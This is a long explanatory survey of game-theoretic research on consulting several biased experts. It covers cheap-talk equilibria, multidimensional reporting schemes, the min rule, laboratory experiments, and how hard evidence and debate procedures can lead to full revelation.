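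The threshold also assumes that the experts don't randomize. Suppose each attaches a random number between 0 and 1 to his report. After a contradiction, the decision-maker combines the two numbers as in the caffeine debate and sets the budget at 0 if the result is below 1/2, and at 1 otherwise. Neither expert can influence this draw. A liar's average loss from it is at least 1/4, compared with *b*² for honesty, so it deters lying for any *b* up to 1/2. But the decision-maker now has to believe that the right budget is either 0 or 1, depending on two random numbers unrelated to the right budget.

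### Experts who speak in turn

Keeping the reports separate matters. Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium is fully revealing when one expert hears the other's report before speaking.

For example, if the right budget is 0.40, the engineer can say 0.45, and the architect, who wants 0.50, will confirm it. The decision-maker can't prevent this by letting the architect name a different figure. Any lower figure would be worse for the architect, and any higher figure that tempted him away from 0.45 would also tempt him when 0.45 was right. Krishna and Morgan found that a second expert biased in the same direction never helps in this setting. But the same two experts would have revealed everything in sealed reports, at least if they hadn't agreed on a story beforehand.

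They found that a second expert with the opposite bias always helps, because he has a reason to object. Suppose the engineer speaks first and the decision-maker follows him unless the treasurer asks for a cut of at least 2*b*, in which case she follows the treasurer. When the engineer's figure is right, the treasurer gains nothing by objecting, since even the smallest cut allowed would leave the budget as far below his favourite as it is now above it. When the figure is too high, the treasurer objects, and the engineer ends up with at most the right budget.

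The rule fails when the engineer reports a figure below 2*b*, because a cut of 2*b* would take the budget below zero. She could allow smaller cuts, but then the treasurer would also use them against honest reports. The best she can do with this rule is to have the engineer report any right budget below 2*b* only as "below 2*b*", and to set the budget at *b* when he does. Her average loss is then 2*b*³/3. At a bias of 1/20, that is about 0.00008, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium with the engineer alone.

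Krishna and Morgan showed that a longer debate between opposed experts, with the possibility of rebuttal, can restore full revelation. In the budget example it can do so by letting the treasurer make the proposal when the right budget is low, with the engineer in the role of objector. For a bias of 0.2, these rules are enough:

1. The engineer either names a figure of at least 0.50 or says that the right budget is below 0.50.
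2. If he names a figure, the treasurer accepts it or asks for a cut of at least 0.40.
3. If he says "below 0.50", the treasurer names a figure, and the engineer accepts it or asks for a rise of at least 0.40.
4. The decision-maker adopts the last figure anyone has named.

Suppose the right budget is 0.30. The engineer says "below 0.50", and the treasurer would like to name 0.20. But if he did, the engineer, who wants 0.50, would reply with 0.60, which is much worse for the treasurer than 0.30. So the treasurer names 0.30 and the engineer accepts. If the engineer had claimed 0.50 at the start, the treasurer would have cut the budget to 0.10, exactly what he wants.

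For both kinds of objection to work in this scheme, there must be room to cut any budget of 0.50 or more by 2*b* and to raise any budget of 0.50 or less by 2*b*, so *b* can again be at most 1/4. Adding more rounds doesn't raise this limit unless the experts randomize. However long the debate, the engineer can speak as he would if the right budget were 0.55, while the treasurer speaks as he would if it were 0.45. The debate then ends in some budget, and the scheme works only if neither expert prefers that budget to the right one. Sealed reports have to pass the same test. Rebuttal makes up for what is lost when the experts hear each other, but it can't make the scheme work when their biases are too far apart.

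### What to believe when the experts disagree

Nearly all these results depend on what the decision-maker believes after reports that should never occur in equilibrium. In the example with a bias of 0.2, the experts reported 0.60 and 0.50, and she responded with a budget of 0. That is her best action only if she is sure the right budget is 0. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows this belief even though neither expert reported 0.

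Battaglini calls such beliefs "ad hoc" and proposes a test in which each expert has a small chance of unknowingly observing a random number instead of the right budget. Reports then sometimes conflict, so Bayes' rule determines what she should believe when they do. In almost all such cases, exactly one expert has made a mistake. If mistaken figures are as evenly spread as the right ones, each expert is equally likely to be wrong, and her best estimate is close to the midpoint. With a 1% chance of error, she should respond to reports of 0.60 and 0.50 with a budget of about 0.55.

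The engineer now has a reason to lie. When the right budget is 0.50, he can report 0.60 and get 0.55. The lower-report rule fails in the same way, because she would no longer believe the lower report. Battaglini proves that when the state is a single number, no equilibrium in which both experts report what they saw passes this test. If both biases are large enough, no fully revealing equilibrium of any kind passes it.

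The objection has less force against the lower-report rule if mistakes are small. If the engineer and the architect each misread the right budget by at most 0.01, the lower report is also within 0.01 of it. The rule is therefore robust in the sense used by Meyer and colleagues, which requires that small discrepancies lead only to small punishments. No rule can meet that standard when the experts have opposed biases and report on a single number. Suppose the bias is 0.2, the engineer reports 0.501 and the treasurer reports 0.500. To deter both lies, the budget must be at most 0.101 or at least 0.900, so a disagreement of 0.001 has to move it by about 0.4.

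The objection doesn't affect the negative results. When the bias is above 1/4, no beliefs support full revelation without randomizing, so stricter requirements on beliefs can't change that conclusion.

### Giving each expert one digit

Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, reply more constructively by designing reports that can't contradict each other, so the decision-maker has no unexpected messages to interpret. Each expert reports only one piece of the figure, and the pieces mean little on their own.

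With ten possible messages for each expert, the engineer reports the second decimal digit of the right budget. The treasurer adds the first two decimal digits and reports the last digit of the sum. If the right budget is between 0.47 and 0.48, the engineer reports 7, and the treasurer reports 1, because 4 + 7 = 11. Only 0.47 fits both reports, so the decision maker sets the budget at the midpoint of that interval, 0.475.

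The engineer would like slightly more, but he can't get it. If he reports 6, the only figure that fits is 0.56, and if he reports 8, it is 0.38. The smallest increase available to him is 0.09, which is too much for an expert whose bias is below 0.04. The treasurer is in a similar position, as his smallest possible cut is 0.10. (Having one of them report the first digit and the other the second wouldn't work, because whoever reported the second digit could shade it by one.)

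If the engineer has the original bias of 1/20 and the treasurer has the opposite bias, seven messages each are enough to divide the range into 49 intervals. The decision-maker's average loss is then about 0.00003. This isn't quite full revelation, but a small chance that an expert has seen a random number no longer matters, because the decision-maker is still almost certain to be right if she takes the reports at face value, and each expert still strictly prefers to report correctly.

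The scheme needs a range that is large compared with the biases. On a range from 0 to 1, this version works only for biases up to 1/16. The two experts must also observe exactly the same number almost all the time. If the right budget is 0.48 and the engineer reads it as 0.4801 while the treasurer reads it as 0.4799, they report 8 and 1, and the budget comes out at 0.385. Meyer and colleagues reject the scheme because it is not robust to such small differences. An expert near a boundary may also shade his report to avoid these errors, and Ambrus and Lu show that this can make the whole scheme fail. Their remedies involve an impartial mediator or a second round of talk. Ambrus and Lu leave open how much experts with small continuous errors can convey in a single round.

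### Which equilibrium people reach

Full revelation is not guaranteed even when it is possible. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) points out that in cheap talk the decision-maker can always ignore one of two experts, so every one-expert equilibrium still exists after she hires a second. A second expert therefore does not help in every equilibrium.

Economists had two rival predictions for experts with opposing biases. In 1989, Gilligan and Krehbiel described an equilibrium in which the decision-maker does worse as the biases grow. In *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules* (2001), Krishna and Morgan showed that she can learn everything if she is free to choose any action, and her payoff would then be the same at every bias up to 1/4.

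Battaglini, Lai and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2017), using a state between 0 and 1 and two experts with equal and opposite biases. The larger bias significantly lowered the decision-makers' payoffs, as Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium predicts. Decision-makers did no better with two experts than with one at either level of bias, partly because single experts revealed more than the theory predicts, which left less for a second expert to add. Conflicting advice also did harm, because decision-makers tended to follow a lone expert's recommendation but often "froze" and ignored both experts when two disagreed.

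The experts in the experiment tended to exaggerate in the direction of their biases, and Battaglini and colleagues found decision-makers averaging the two reports. Averaging is sensible if the experts exaggerate by similar amounts in opposite directions, but it gives each a reason to exaggerate more. The fully revealing equilibrium requires the decision-maker to respond to a small disagreement with an extreme budget, and the experts to expect this.

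## Two biased experts reporting on several issues at once

An expert who wants too much money for roads may have no reason to lie about parks. A decision-maker with two issues to decide can ask each expert about the issue on which he shares her goals.

Suppose the decision-maker must decide how much to change spending on roads and on parks, in millions of dollars. Each change can be any number, positive or negative. The engineer and a park ranger both know the right changes. The engineer wants $1 million more than is right for roads and exactly the right amount for parks, so his bias is (1, 0). The ranger's bias is (0, 1). The decision-maker's loss is the sum of her squared errors on the two issues, and each expert's loss is the same sum measured from the changes he wants.

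The decision maker takes the parks figure from the engineer and the roads figure from the ranger. Suppose the right changes are 4 for roads and 3 for parks. If the ranger is honest, roads get 4 whatever the engineer says. The engineer wants 5 for roads, but he can only affect parks, where he wants 3, so he says 3. The ranger is honest for the same reason, so the decision maker learns both figures exactly.

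Battaglini proved that a version of this scheme works for any two biases that don't lie along the same line, however large they are. But when the experts report on a single number between 0 and 1, equal and opposite biases above 1/4 rule out full revelation unless the experts randomize.

### Biases that are not at right angles

Now suppose the ranger wants 1 more for each of roads and parks, so his bias is (1, 1). She can't trust him about either issue separately. But if the total is fixed, he has no reason to move money from one to the other, because he would lose more on one issue than he gained on the other. So she asks the engineer for the total and the ranger for the roads figure, and gives parks the difference. If the right changes are the same as before, the engineer should say 7 and the ranger 4.

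If the ranger is honest, roads get 4, and the engineer's total affects only parks. The engineer wants the right amount for parks, so he reports the right total.

If the engineer is honest, the total is 7. The ranger would like 5 for roads and 4 for parks, a total of 9. He minimizes his loss by truthfully reporting 4 for roads, which leaves 3 for parks and gives a loss of 1² + 1² = 2. If he says 5 for roads, parks get only 2, and his loss is 0² + 2² = 4. If he says 3, parks get 4, and his loss is 2² + 0² = 4.

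The general proof follows the same steps. Write θ for the right pair of figures and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the two biases. The product *b*₁·θ multiplies the matching entries of the two pairs and adds the results, so (1, 1)·(4, 3) is 7. The first expert reports *b*₂·θ and the second reports *b*₁·θ. She then chooses the pair *y* for which

*b*₁·*y* = the second expert's number, and *b*₂·*y* = the first expert's number.

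Suppose the second expert is honest. Whatever the first one reports, *y* differs from θ by some *v* with *b*₁·*v* = 0, which means that *v* is at right angles to his bias. By Pythagoras' theorem, his loss is

|*v* − *b*₁|² = |*v*|² + |*b*₁|².

This is smallest when *v* is zero, which is what he gets by being honest. The argument for the second expert is the same.

### Why direction matters and size does not

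The size of the bias enters the formula only through |*b*₁|², a loss the first expert can't avoid. An engineer who wants 100 more for roads loses 10,000 by not getting it, but he still has no reason to lie about parks.

Battaglini used this result to address a puzzle about the US Congress. Models with a single issue imply that the House should learn little from committees with extreme preferences, yet the political scientist Keith Krehbiel found that about a third of committees differed significantly from the House. In Battaglini's model, an extreme committee can be fully informative if a second expert is biased in a different direction.

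The two reports can't contradict each other because they are about different things. If the engineer says that the total is 50 and the ranger says that roads should get 4, the decision maker may be surprised that parks should get 46, but exactly one pair of figures fits both reports. She never has to decide what to believe after an impossible combination. Battaglini argues that the scheme therefore passes the test that honest reports on a single number failed. In that test, each expert has a small chance of having seen a random state.

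The scheme also resists collusion. In the first example, both experts would prefer an extra 0.5 on each issue, which would cut each one's loss from 1 to 0.5. But if the ranger overstates roads by 0.5, the engineer still does best by giving the right figure for parks, so the agreement would not hold. Given her rule, honesty is a dominant strategy for both. When the ranger's bias is (1, 1), the engineer's best report depends on the ranger's, but Battaglini proved that, with squared losses, honesty is still the only equilibrium between the two experts.

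In that second example, the experts must report separately. If the ranger heard the engineer's total first, he would split any excess evenly between roads and parks. The engineer could then overstate the total by 1, which would add 0.5 to roads and 0.5 to parks, and the engineer would prefer that to the result of reporting truthfully. Battaglini gives a further condition under which experts who speak in turn can also reveal everything.

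The scheme fails when both biases lie along the same line. If the engineer's bias is (1, 0) and the ranger's is (2, 0) or (−2, 0), she can trust both experts about parks but neither about roads. For roads, she has to compare their two reports on a single number, as she would if roads were the only issue.

In theory, any angle between the biases is enough, but when the angle is small the reports must be extremely precise. Suppose the ranger's bias is (1, 0.01). The engineer reports the roads figure plus a hundredth of the parks figure, and the ranger reports the roads figure. To find the parks figure, the decision-maker subtracts the ranger's report from the engineer's and multiplies by 100, so an error of 0.01 in the engineer's report changes her parks figure by 1.

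She also has to know the directions of the biases exactly. If she thinks the engineer's bias is (100, 0) but it is really (100, 20), he will overstate parks by 20 in the first scheme. A mistake about direction does more harm when the bias is larger.

Battaglini's motivating example is the 1977 debate over the Clean Air Act, in which environmental groups talked to the House mostly about health and the car industry mostly about jobs. The example fits his model awkwardly, because if each lobby was biased only on its own subject, the House should have believed the industry about health and the environmentalists about jobs.

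### When the choices are limited

So far she could choose any pair of figures, but Ambrus and Takahashi show what changes when her choices are restricted. In their example, a policymaker divides a fixed budget between education and the military, and whatever is left goes to healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much for education, and a right-wing analyst wants too much for the military.

Following Battaglini, she would take the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. Suppose the budget is 100 and the correct division is 50 for education, 40 for the military and 10 for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst correctly says 50 for education but the left-wing analyst says 60 for the military, the two figures add up to 110, which exceeds the budget. The reports contradict each other again, and she needs a response that gives neither analyst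 a reason to cause a contradiction.

In this case she can respond to contradictory reports by giving everything to healthcare, which is worse for both analysts than the right division, however large their biases are. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, though she has to believe, whenever the reports contradict each other, that healthcare should get the whole budget.

The general test extends the one for a single number, where her response to conflicting reports had to lie outside two intervals, one for each possible liar. With two issues, the intervals become discs. The centre of each disc is the policy that one expert would want if the other's report were right, and the radius is the size of his own bias. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible exactly when, for every pair of reports, the two discs leave some available policy uncovered. (With three or more issues,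 the discs become balls.)

To see how it can fail, suppose she has to choose a site for a hospital on a round island of radius 1 km. One expert wants it 1.5 km further west than the right site. When the right site is the easternmost point of the island, his preferred site is half a kilometre west of the centre, and the easternmost point is the farthest point on the island from it. The only way to stop him from lying is to build on the easternmost point whatever he says.

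Now suppose that the second expert wants the hospital slightly further north, and that the right site is on the shore just south of the easternmost point. If he names the easternmost point, the two reports conflict, but they would conflict in the same way if that point were the right site and the first expert were lying. She has to respond by choosing the easternmost point, which is what the second expert wanted.

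The table gives Ambrus and Takahashi's conditions for several sets of policies.

| What she can choose | When full revelation is possible |
|---|---|
| Any point in the plane | Always |
| A point on a round island of radius 1 | If the biases point in the same direction, or neither is longer than 1 |
| A point in a square with sides of length 1 | Always, if the biases never have opposite signs on an issue; if they do on some issue, never when either expert's bias is above 1/2 on both issues |
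| A three-way budget, with biases towards education and the military | Always |

An expert with a very large bias ranks policies almost entirely by how far they go in the direction of his bias. Full revelation remains possible however large the biases become only if the same policy is worst for both experts by this measure. In the budget example, that policy is giving everything to healthcare. On a round island, each direction has a different worst point, so two experts have the same worst point only if they are biased in the same direction. Further rounds of talk don't help once the biases are large enough.

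The number of issues therefore matters less than Battaglini's theorem suggests. If her choices are bounded, large biases can prevent full revelation whether she decides one issue or several. But with at least two issues, and under mild conditions on how likely the states are, Ambrus and Takahashi construct an equilibrium that still conveys some information however large the experts' biases are, as long as they don't point in exactly opposite directions.

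### Large punishments for small discrepancies

Giving the whole budget to healthcare is a drastic response if one analyst says 40 for the military and the other says 41. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider a stricter requirement, *diagonal continuity*. As the states the two experts have seen get closer to each other, her choice must approach the one she would make if both had seen the same state. If the experts then make small errors that nobody expects, she makes only a small error too. (Stability plays a similar part in debate.)

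This requirement rules out full revelation on the round island, however small the biases are, unless they point in the same direction. Suppose one expert wants the hospital 100 metres further east and the other wants it 100 metres further north. On the south-western shore, they name sites a few metres apart, with the first expert's site to the south-east of the second's.

If the north-western site is right, the first expert lied. To deter him with a nearby site, she must build no further east than the north-western site. If the south-eastern site is right, the second expert lied, and she must build no further north than that site. The only nearby places that meet both conditions are in the sea. She can therefore deter both experts only by moving the hospital about 140 metres or more, even though they disagree by only a few metres.

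A square island with sides facing the four compass directions does not have this problem, because its south-western corner is both the westernmost and the southernmost place she could choose. But the requirement also rules out full revelation on the square island if one expert wants to go north-east and the other wants to go even slightly west.

### Taking the lower figure on every issue

Meyer and colleagues study a decision-maker who doesn't know how large the biases are, or even an upper limit on them, though in the simplest version she knows their directions. Their solution, the *min rule*, extends the lower-report rule to several issues. In the budget example, each analyst reports a complete division of the budget. The decision-maker gives education and the military the lower of the two figures reported for each, and gives healthcare the rest.

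| | Education | Military | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing analyst (honest) | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Left-wing analyst (lying) | 35 | 60 | 5 |
| Battaglini's rule | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| Min rule | 35 | 40 | 25 |

If one analyst is honest, the other can only push a figure below its right level. The left-wing analyst wants more for education and the right amount for the military, so he can't gain from lowering either figure, however large his bias. The result is always affordable because the two lower figures can't total more than the education and military figures in either report. If the reports differ by 1, each figure moves by at most 1.

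The min rule also resists collusion in this example. Suppose the right division is 30 for education, 30 for the military and 40 for healthcare, and each analyst is biased by 20. If both report 40, 40 and 20, each analyst's loss falls from 400 to 200. But the left-wing analyst can then cut his loss to 100 by reporting 30 for the military, so he has a reason to break the agreement. Meyer and colleagues showed that with two issues and no limit on the biases, if experts can collude against the min rule, they can also collude against any other rule that supports full revelation.

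They also give a simple test of when full revelation is possible for biases of unlimited size in two known directions. Each smooth point on the edge of the set of available policies has an arrow pointing straight inwards. Full revelation is possible exactly when no such arrow falls strictly between the two bias directions. The budget triangle has three edges, whose arrows point towards more education spending, more military spending, and less of both. None lies strictly between the two bias directions, more education spending and more military spending, so the triangle passes. The shore of a round island has arrows in every direction, so it fails.

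The min rule can also work when she doesn't know the directions of the biases. Suppose either analyst might want more for education, more for the military, or any mixture. The lower figures still deter both, because a lie can only reduce what a liar wants more of. She doesn't need to know which analyst is left-wing. With two issues, she needs to consider only the two most different directions the biases could have. With three or more, testing the extreme directions two at a time isn't enough. Meyer and colleagues give an example in which every such pair passes but full revelation is impossible.

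Their main theorem seems to contradict Ambrus and Takahashi. It implies that if the directions are known and full revelation is possible, it is possible with only small punishments for small discrepancies. Yet on the round island, when biases are small, full revelation is possible but never with small punishments.

The two results make different assumptions about what she knows. On the island, she knows that the experts' biases are small, so she can deter them by moving the hospital a long way, which is bad for them in any direction. If the biases could be of any size, no site would be far enough away, and full revelation would be impossible on the island. Meyer and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply in that case, since it covers only cases in which full revelation is possible.

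Where their theorem applies, a punishment works because it lies in a direction that both experts dislike, however far away it is. The decision maker therefore needs to move only a short way in that direction. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is convex, so if she can choose the reported policies and a distant punishment, she can also choose any policy between them.

### Experts who see slightly different things

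The min rule limits the harm from small errors, but the decision-maker and the experts in this model don't expect any. If they expected errors, the experts' incentives would also change.

Even a single expert who is biased about only one issue can have reason to lie about another. *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Levy and Razin, 2007) points out that information about one issue is often also information about another. If places that need more parks usually need more roads too, a high parks figure makes the decision-maker raise her estimate for roads, so an engineer who is biased only toward building roads exaggerates the need for parks. An earlier version of the paper, *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that when the conflict of interest is large enough, a single expert can convey nothing except in cases that disappear with the slightest change to the model.

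Battaglini's scheme avoids this because the ranger has already told her the exact roads figure, so the parks figure can't change her mind about it. Levy and Razin observe that this "hinges on the assumption" that both experts know exactly the same thing. Their theorem is about one expert, but a small calculation shows how the problem returns with two.

Suppose the right figures for roads and parks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the ranger's reading of the roads figure has a standard error of 0.1. Her best estimate for roads then gives about 98.7% of the weight to the ranger's reading and 1.3% to the value predicted from the parks figure. Each increase of 1 in the engineer's parks report raises her roads estimate by about 0.0066. An engineer with a bias of 1 would want her to overestimate parks by only 0.0066, which hardly matters. With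 a bias of 100, he would want her to overestimate parks by 0.66, so the size of the bias matters again.

Ambrus and Lu describe a later result by Battaglini in which noisy experts do reveal everything they know about several issues. It requires that, before hearing the experts, the decision maker considers every state in an unlimited range equally likely, so she can't infer anything about roads from a figure for parks. Ambrus and Lu point out that the result doesn't extend to ordinary probability distributions.

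For a single number, they found that an impartial mediator can obtain everything that noisy experts know. Suppose each expert's reading is within 0.01 of the right figure, so two honest readings can't be more than 0.02 apart. The scheme works as follows:

1. Each expert privately tells the mediator his reading.
2. If both readings could be honest, the mediator passes them on.
3. If they are too far apart, the mediator draws a number at random and passes on a fake pair of readings close to it.
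4. The decision-maker acts on the pair she receives. In equilibrium nobody lies, so she has no reason to suspect a fake.

The random number comes from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values so often that the experts' expected loss is infinite. Any lie has some chance of producing an impossible pair, so no lie is worth the risk. The scheme works for large errors as well as small ones.

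But it depends heavily on the infinite loss. If each expert's error is equally likely to be anything up to 0.01 in either direction, halving a small lie halves what the expert gains from it but cuts his chance of being caught to a quarter, so if his loss had any limit, a small enough lie would benefit him.

Ambrus and Lu's other scheme needs no mediator and can work when the range is large but limited. In the first round, one expert announces how to divide the range into intervals, chosen so that no boundary separates his reading from any reading the other expert could have. In the second round, each expert reports one piece of the label of the interval containing both readings, much as in Ambrus and Lu's scheme with digits. This scheme works only for a narrower class of errors.

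### A laboratory test on two circles

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's equilibrium with 249 students at New York University. In each round, a computer picked a random point on each of two circles, to the nearest degree. Two students acting as experts saw both points, and each recommended a point on each circle to a third student, the decision-maker, who chose the final points. All three earned more the closer the final points were to their own favourite points. Each student played five rounds in each role, then at least five more as the decision-maker.

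The experiment used circles, which have no edges, so any two recommendations were compatible with some possible state. There were 360 × 360 = 129,600 states, all equally likely.

Vespa and Wilson compared three pairs of biases. In each pair, the biases were about 60 degrees in size and at right angles to each other. In the first pair, each expert was biased on only one circle. The other two pairs were rotated so that both experts were biased on both circles. In theory, a fully revealing equilibrium exists in all three cases.

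In practice, rotating the biases made a great difference. In the final rounds, 58 of 240 choices were exactly right with the unrotated biases, compared with 1 of 665 with the rotated biases. The table shows accuracy on a scale from 0% for babbling to 100% for full revelation.

| Biases of the two experts, in degrees | Accuracy | Exaggerations roughly in the direction of the expert's own bias | Accuracy available from combining the reports correctly |
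|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 60) and (60, 0) | 77% | 82% | – |
| (−30, 50) and (50, 30) | 56% | 59% | 81% |
| (−45, 45) and (45, 45) | 39% | 49% | 72% |

Most experts exaggerated in the direction of their own bias. This does no harm if the decision-maker responds correctly, because it doesn't change the part of the report that she needs. Suppose the right point is at 100 degrees on both circles and the biases are those in the last row. The first expert exaggerates by his full bias and recommends 55 and 145. The second exaggerates by twice his bias and recommends 190 and 190.

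The first expert's lie doesn't change the sum of his two figures, which is 200, and the second expert's lie doesn't change the difference between his, which is 0. The only figures with that sum and difference are 100 and 100.

The students who made the decisions instead treated each circle as a separate problem. Vespa and Wilson found no sign that a disagreement on one circle affected the students' choice on the other. When the experts were biased in opposite directions on a circle, most students averaged the two recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased expert. When the experts were biased in the same direction, most took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often close to the smaller bias. In the example, this would give 122.5 on the first circle and 100 on the second.

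These are sensible ways to handle each circle on its own, and they lead to the right answer when the biases are unrotated. In that treatment, just over half of the decision-makers put almost all the weight for each circle on the expert who was unbiased on it.

With the rotated biases, the decision-makers' habits were only partly responsible for the shortfall from full revelation. Even perfect use of the recommendations would have fallen well short (last column), because the experts' exaggerations were less regular than the theory requires. The experts could also have gained by exaggerating more, so their behaviour might have become less informative with further practice.

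Vespa and Wilson also describe an experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang that tested Ambrus and Takahashi's point about limited choices. Decision-makers learned significantly less when the experts' messages could imply an impossible state.

Vespa and Wilson suggest that a decision-maker who controls how the question is asked could try to recreate the unrotated case. For example, when the ranger wanted more for both roads and parks, she could ask him about the total and the split instead of about each one. He is unbiased about the split, so she could believe him about it.

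## Experts who can show evidence, and rules fixed in advance

A cheap-talk expert can report any figure, whatever the truth is, but many real experts have to back up what they say. An engineer can withhold some of his invoices and surveys, but he can't produce a genuine one that shows something false. Economists call a message *hard evidence* if an expert can send it only when it is true.

With hard evidence, a single expert can be enough, however large his bias. Suppose the engineer can prove any true statement of the form "the right budget is at least *x*", and the right budget is 0.40. The decision-maker knows he wants more money, so she assumes the right budget is no higher than the figure he proves. He can't prove 0.41, and proving only 0.35 would get him 0.35, so he proves 0.40. Vagueness doesn't help him, because she takes it as a sign that he has nothing better to show.

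Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that, for this reason, competition between experts may be unnecessary. But the decision-maker has to reason well and know both the relevant variables and what the expert wants. If she doesn't know whether he wants more money or less, she can't tell whether he is saying "between 0.3 and 0.5" to hide a low figure or a high one.

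A rival can make up for what she doesn't know. Suppose she also consults the treasurer, who wants too small a budget, and both experts can prove what the right budget is:

1. If she is about to set a budget that is too high, the treasurer prefers the right one, so he proves it.
2. If she is about to set a budget that is too low, the engineer does the same.
3. Nobody can rebut the proof, because it is true.

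The decision-maker only has to believe what the experts prove. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's summary, the condition is that in each state, some expert wants her to know that state. The engineer and the treasurer meet this condition at any bias, whereas in cheap talk their biases could be at most 1/4 unless they randomized. The engineer and the architect, who both want too much, don't meet it, because neither would correct a budget that was slightly too high. Milgrom and Roberts warn that when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough unless the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed.

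These results assume that nobody can forge evidence. Vaccari (2023) points out that experts can often misreport at a reasonable cost, which puts many real disputes between hard evidence and cheap talk.

### How little evidence is enough

The treasurer could prove the exact budget, but experts can often prove much less. *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (Lipman and Seppi, 1995) showed that "surprisingly little provability" is enough if the experts' preferences conflict. *Language and Economics* (Lipman, 2002) explains the result with an example much like the following.

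A court has to decide how much a defendant owes a claimant, in whole dollars from $1 to $1,000. Both parties know the right amount. The claimant wants a high award and has no evidence. The defendant wants a low award and has documents that each prove only that one particular amount is wrong. The court has time for two messages.

It may seem best to ignore the claimant and ask the defendant for two documents. But the defendant would always show whichever pair led to the lowest award, and he has any given pair in at least 998 of the 1,000 cases. The court would therefore make the same award in nearly every case. It does much better with these rules:

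1. The claimant names an amount.
2. The defendant may show one document.
3. If the document rules out the claimant's amount, the court awards the lowest amount that is still possible. Otherwise it awards what the claimant asked for.

If the right amount is $400 and the claimant asks for $500, the defendant shows that $500 is wrong and the claimant gets $1. The defendant has no document to refute a claim of $400, so the claimant asks for that amount. As Lipman notes, one unsupported claim and one document are more useful to the court than 500 documents from the defendant. The claim helps because it gives the defendant a single figure to refute.

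Lipman calls the general version "believe unless refuted". The experts speak in some order, each at least once. The decision-maker accepts a claim until a later speaker refutes it and makes another. Her conclusion is the last claim she accepted.

Some false claims cannot be refuted, so the rule also needs a burden of proof. Suppose a tax inspector and a company's accountant both have ledgers that can prove the company earned at least a certain amount but can't prove it earned no more. If the company earned $3 million, no ledger can refute a claim that it earned $5 million. The rule therefore requires anyone who claims $5 million to show a ledger for at least that much. If the company earned $5 million and the accountant claims $3 million, the inspector can show a ledger for $5 million and replace the claim.

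The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that for any two conclusions the decision-maker might reach, some expert prefers one and some expert prefers the other. The other assumption, *refutability*, is that if any evidence available in the true state refutes a false claim, then some evidence that meets the burden of proof for the true state refutes it too. The argument then goes as follows:

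1. Suppose the debate would end in a false conclusion. Some expert would prefer the truth.
2. When his turn comes, the claim that stands has met its burden of proof. If it is false, evidence exists that refutes it.
3. By refutability, he can choose evidence that also meets the burden of proof for the truth. He shows it and claims the truth.
4. Nobody can refute a true claim, so the truth becomes the decision-maker's conclusion.

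Therefore, no equilibrium between the experts leads to a false conclusion, and the decision-maker doesn't need to know which way each expert is biased. In cheap talk, by contrast, full revelation was impossible when the second expert heard the first, unless there was a chance for rebuttal.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* also favours hearing opposed parties in turn.

This 2022 paper studies how to consult people so that everyone gets the payoff they would get if the decision-maker knew the truth. Consulting parties with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, is the only arrangement that achieves this, resists collusion and is minimal. The decision-maker doesn't have to commit to a rule beforehand.

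### Five reports and time for two

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied which rules lead to the fewest wrong verdicts when a judge may not have time for enough evidence to settle the matter. In an example from the paper that fits their model, two debaters argue about which of two television channels is better. There is a report for each weekday on which channel was better that day, and the judge wants to choose the channel that won on most days. Both debaters know all five reports, but each can show only those in his own favour, and the judge has time for only two reports in total.

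The five reports can turn out in 32 ways. The table gives the best result for each of the three procedures and for a fourth that allows unsupported claims.

| Procedure | A best rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater shows two reports | He wins if both are from Monday to Wednesday, or if they are Thursday's and Friday's | 4 |
| Both show one report at the same time | The first wins unless the second shows a neighbouring day, counting Friday and Monday as neighbours | 5 |
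| Each shows one report, in turn | The second wins only with certain replies | 3 |
| The first names three days without proof, and the second may show one report | The second wins if his report is for one of those days | 0 |

If any two reports were enough for the single debater to win, he would win wrongly in the ten cases where he has exactly two. Splitting the week into two groups and requiring both reports to come from the same group reduces the wrong wins to four. He never loses wrongly, because if three days are in his favour, at least two must fall in the same group. When both debaters show a report at the same time, the verdict is effectively a coin toss in ten cases, which counts as five wrong verdicts.

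The best rule for speaking in turn is less obvious:

| The first debater shows | The second wins only by showing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Lipman explains the rule by treating each report as a claim about other days. A debater who shows Tuesday's report is claiming Tuesday, Wednesday and Friday, and the second debater can refute this with Wednesday's or Friday's report. There are ten possible three-day majorities but only five reports with which to claim them. Monday's report therefore has to represent every majority that includes Monday and Tuesday, and Wednesday's report every majority that includes Wednesday and Thursday. A debater who has only the two days in one of those pairs wrongly wins. The rule also leaves out the majority of Monday, Wednesday and Friday,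 so a debater with those three days wrongly loses.

Under this rule, neither Monday's report nor Wednesday's counts as an answer to the other, so the side that cites its report first wins, although both reports contain equally good evidence. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule has a pair like this. They suggest that this result may explain an apparent fallacy in how people choose counterarguments. When they asked 58 students how to answer an opponent who had cited Tuesday's report, about 69% preferred Wednesday's to Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday's report to cite Thursday's sounds like an admission that Wednesday's favours the opponent.

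People would struggle to use the optimal rule, though, because it is hard to put into words. In another example, the five reports are about cities, two of which are in the Far East. When the debaters speak in turn, the best rule that mentions only this distinction requires the second debater to answer a Far Eastern city with the other one, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. This rule gives seven wrong verdicts. Requiring a single debater to show two cities from the same group gives only four, so when the rules have to be simple, adding an opponent can lead to more wrong verdicts.

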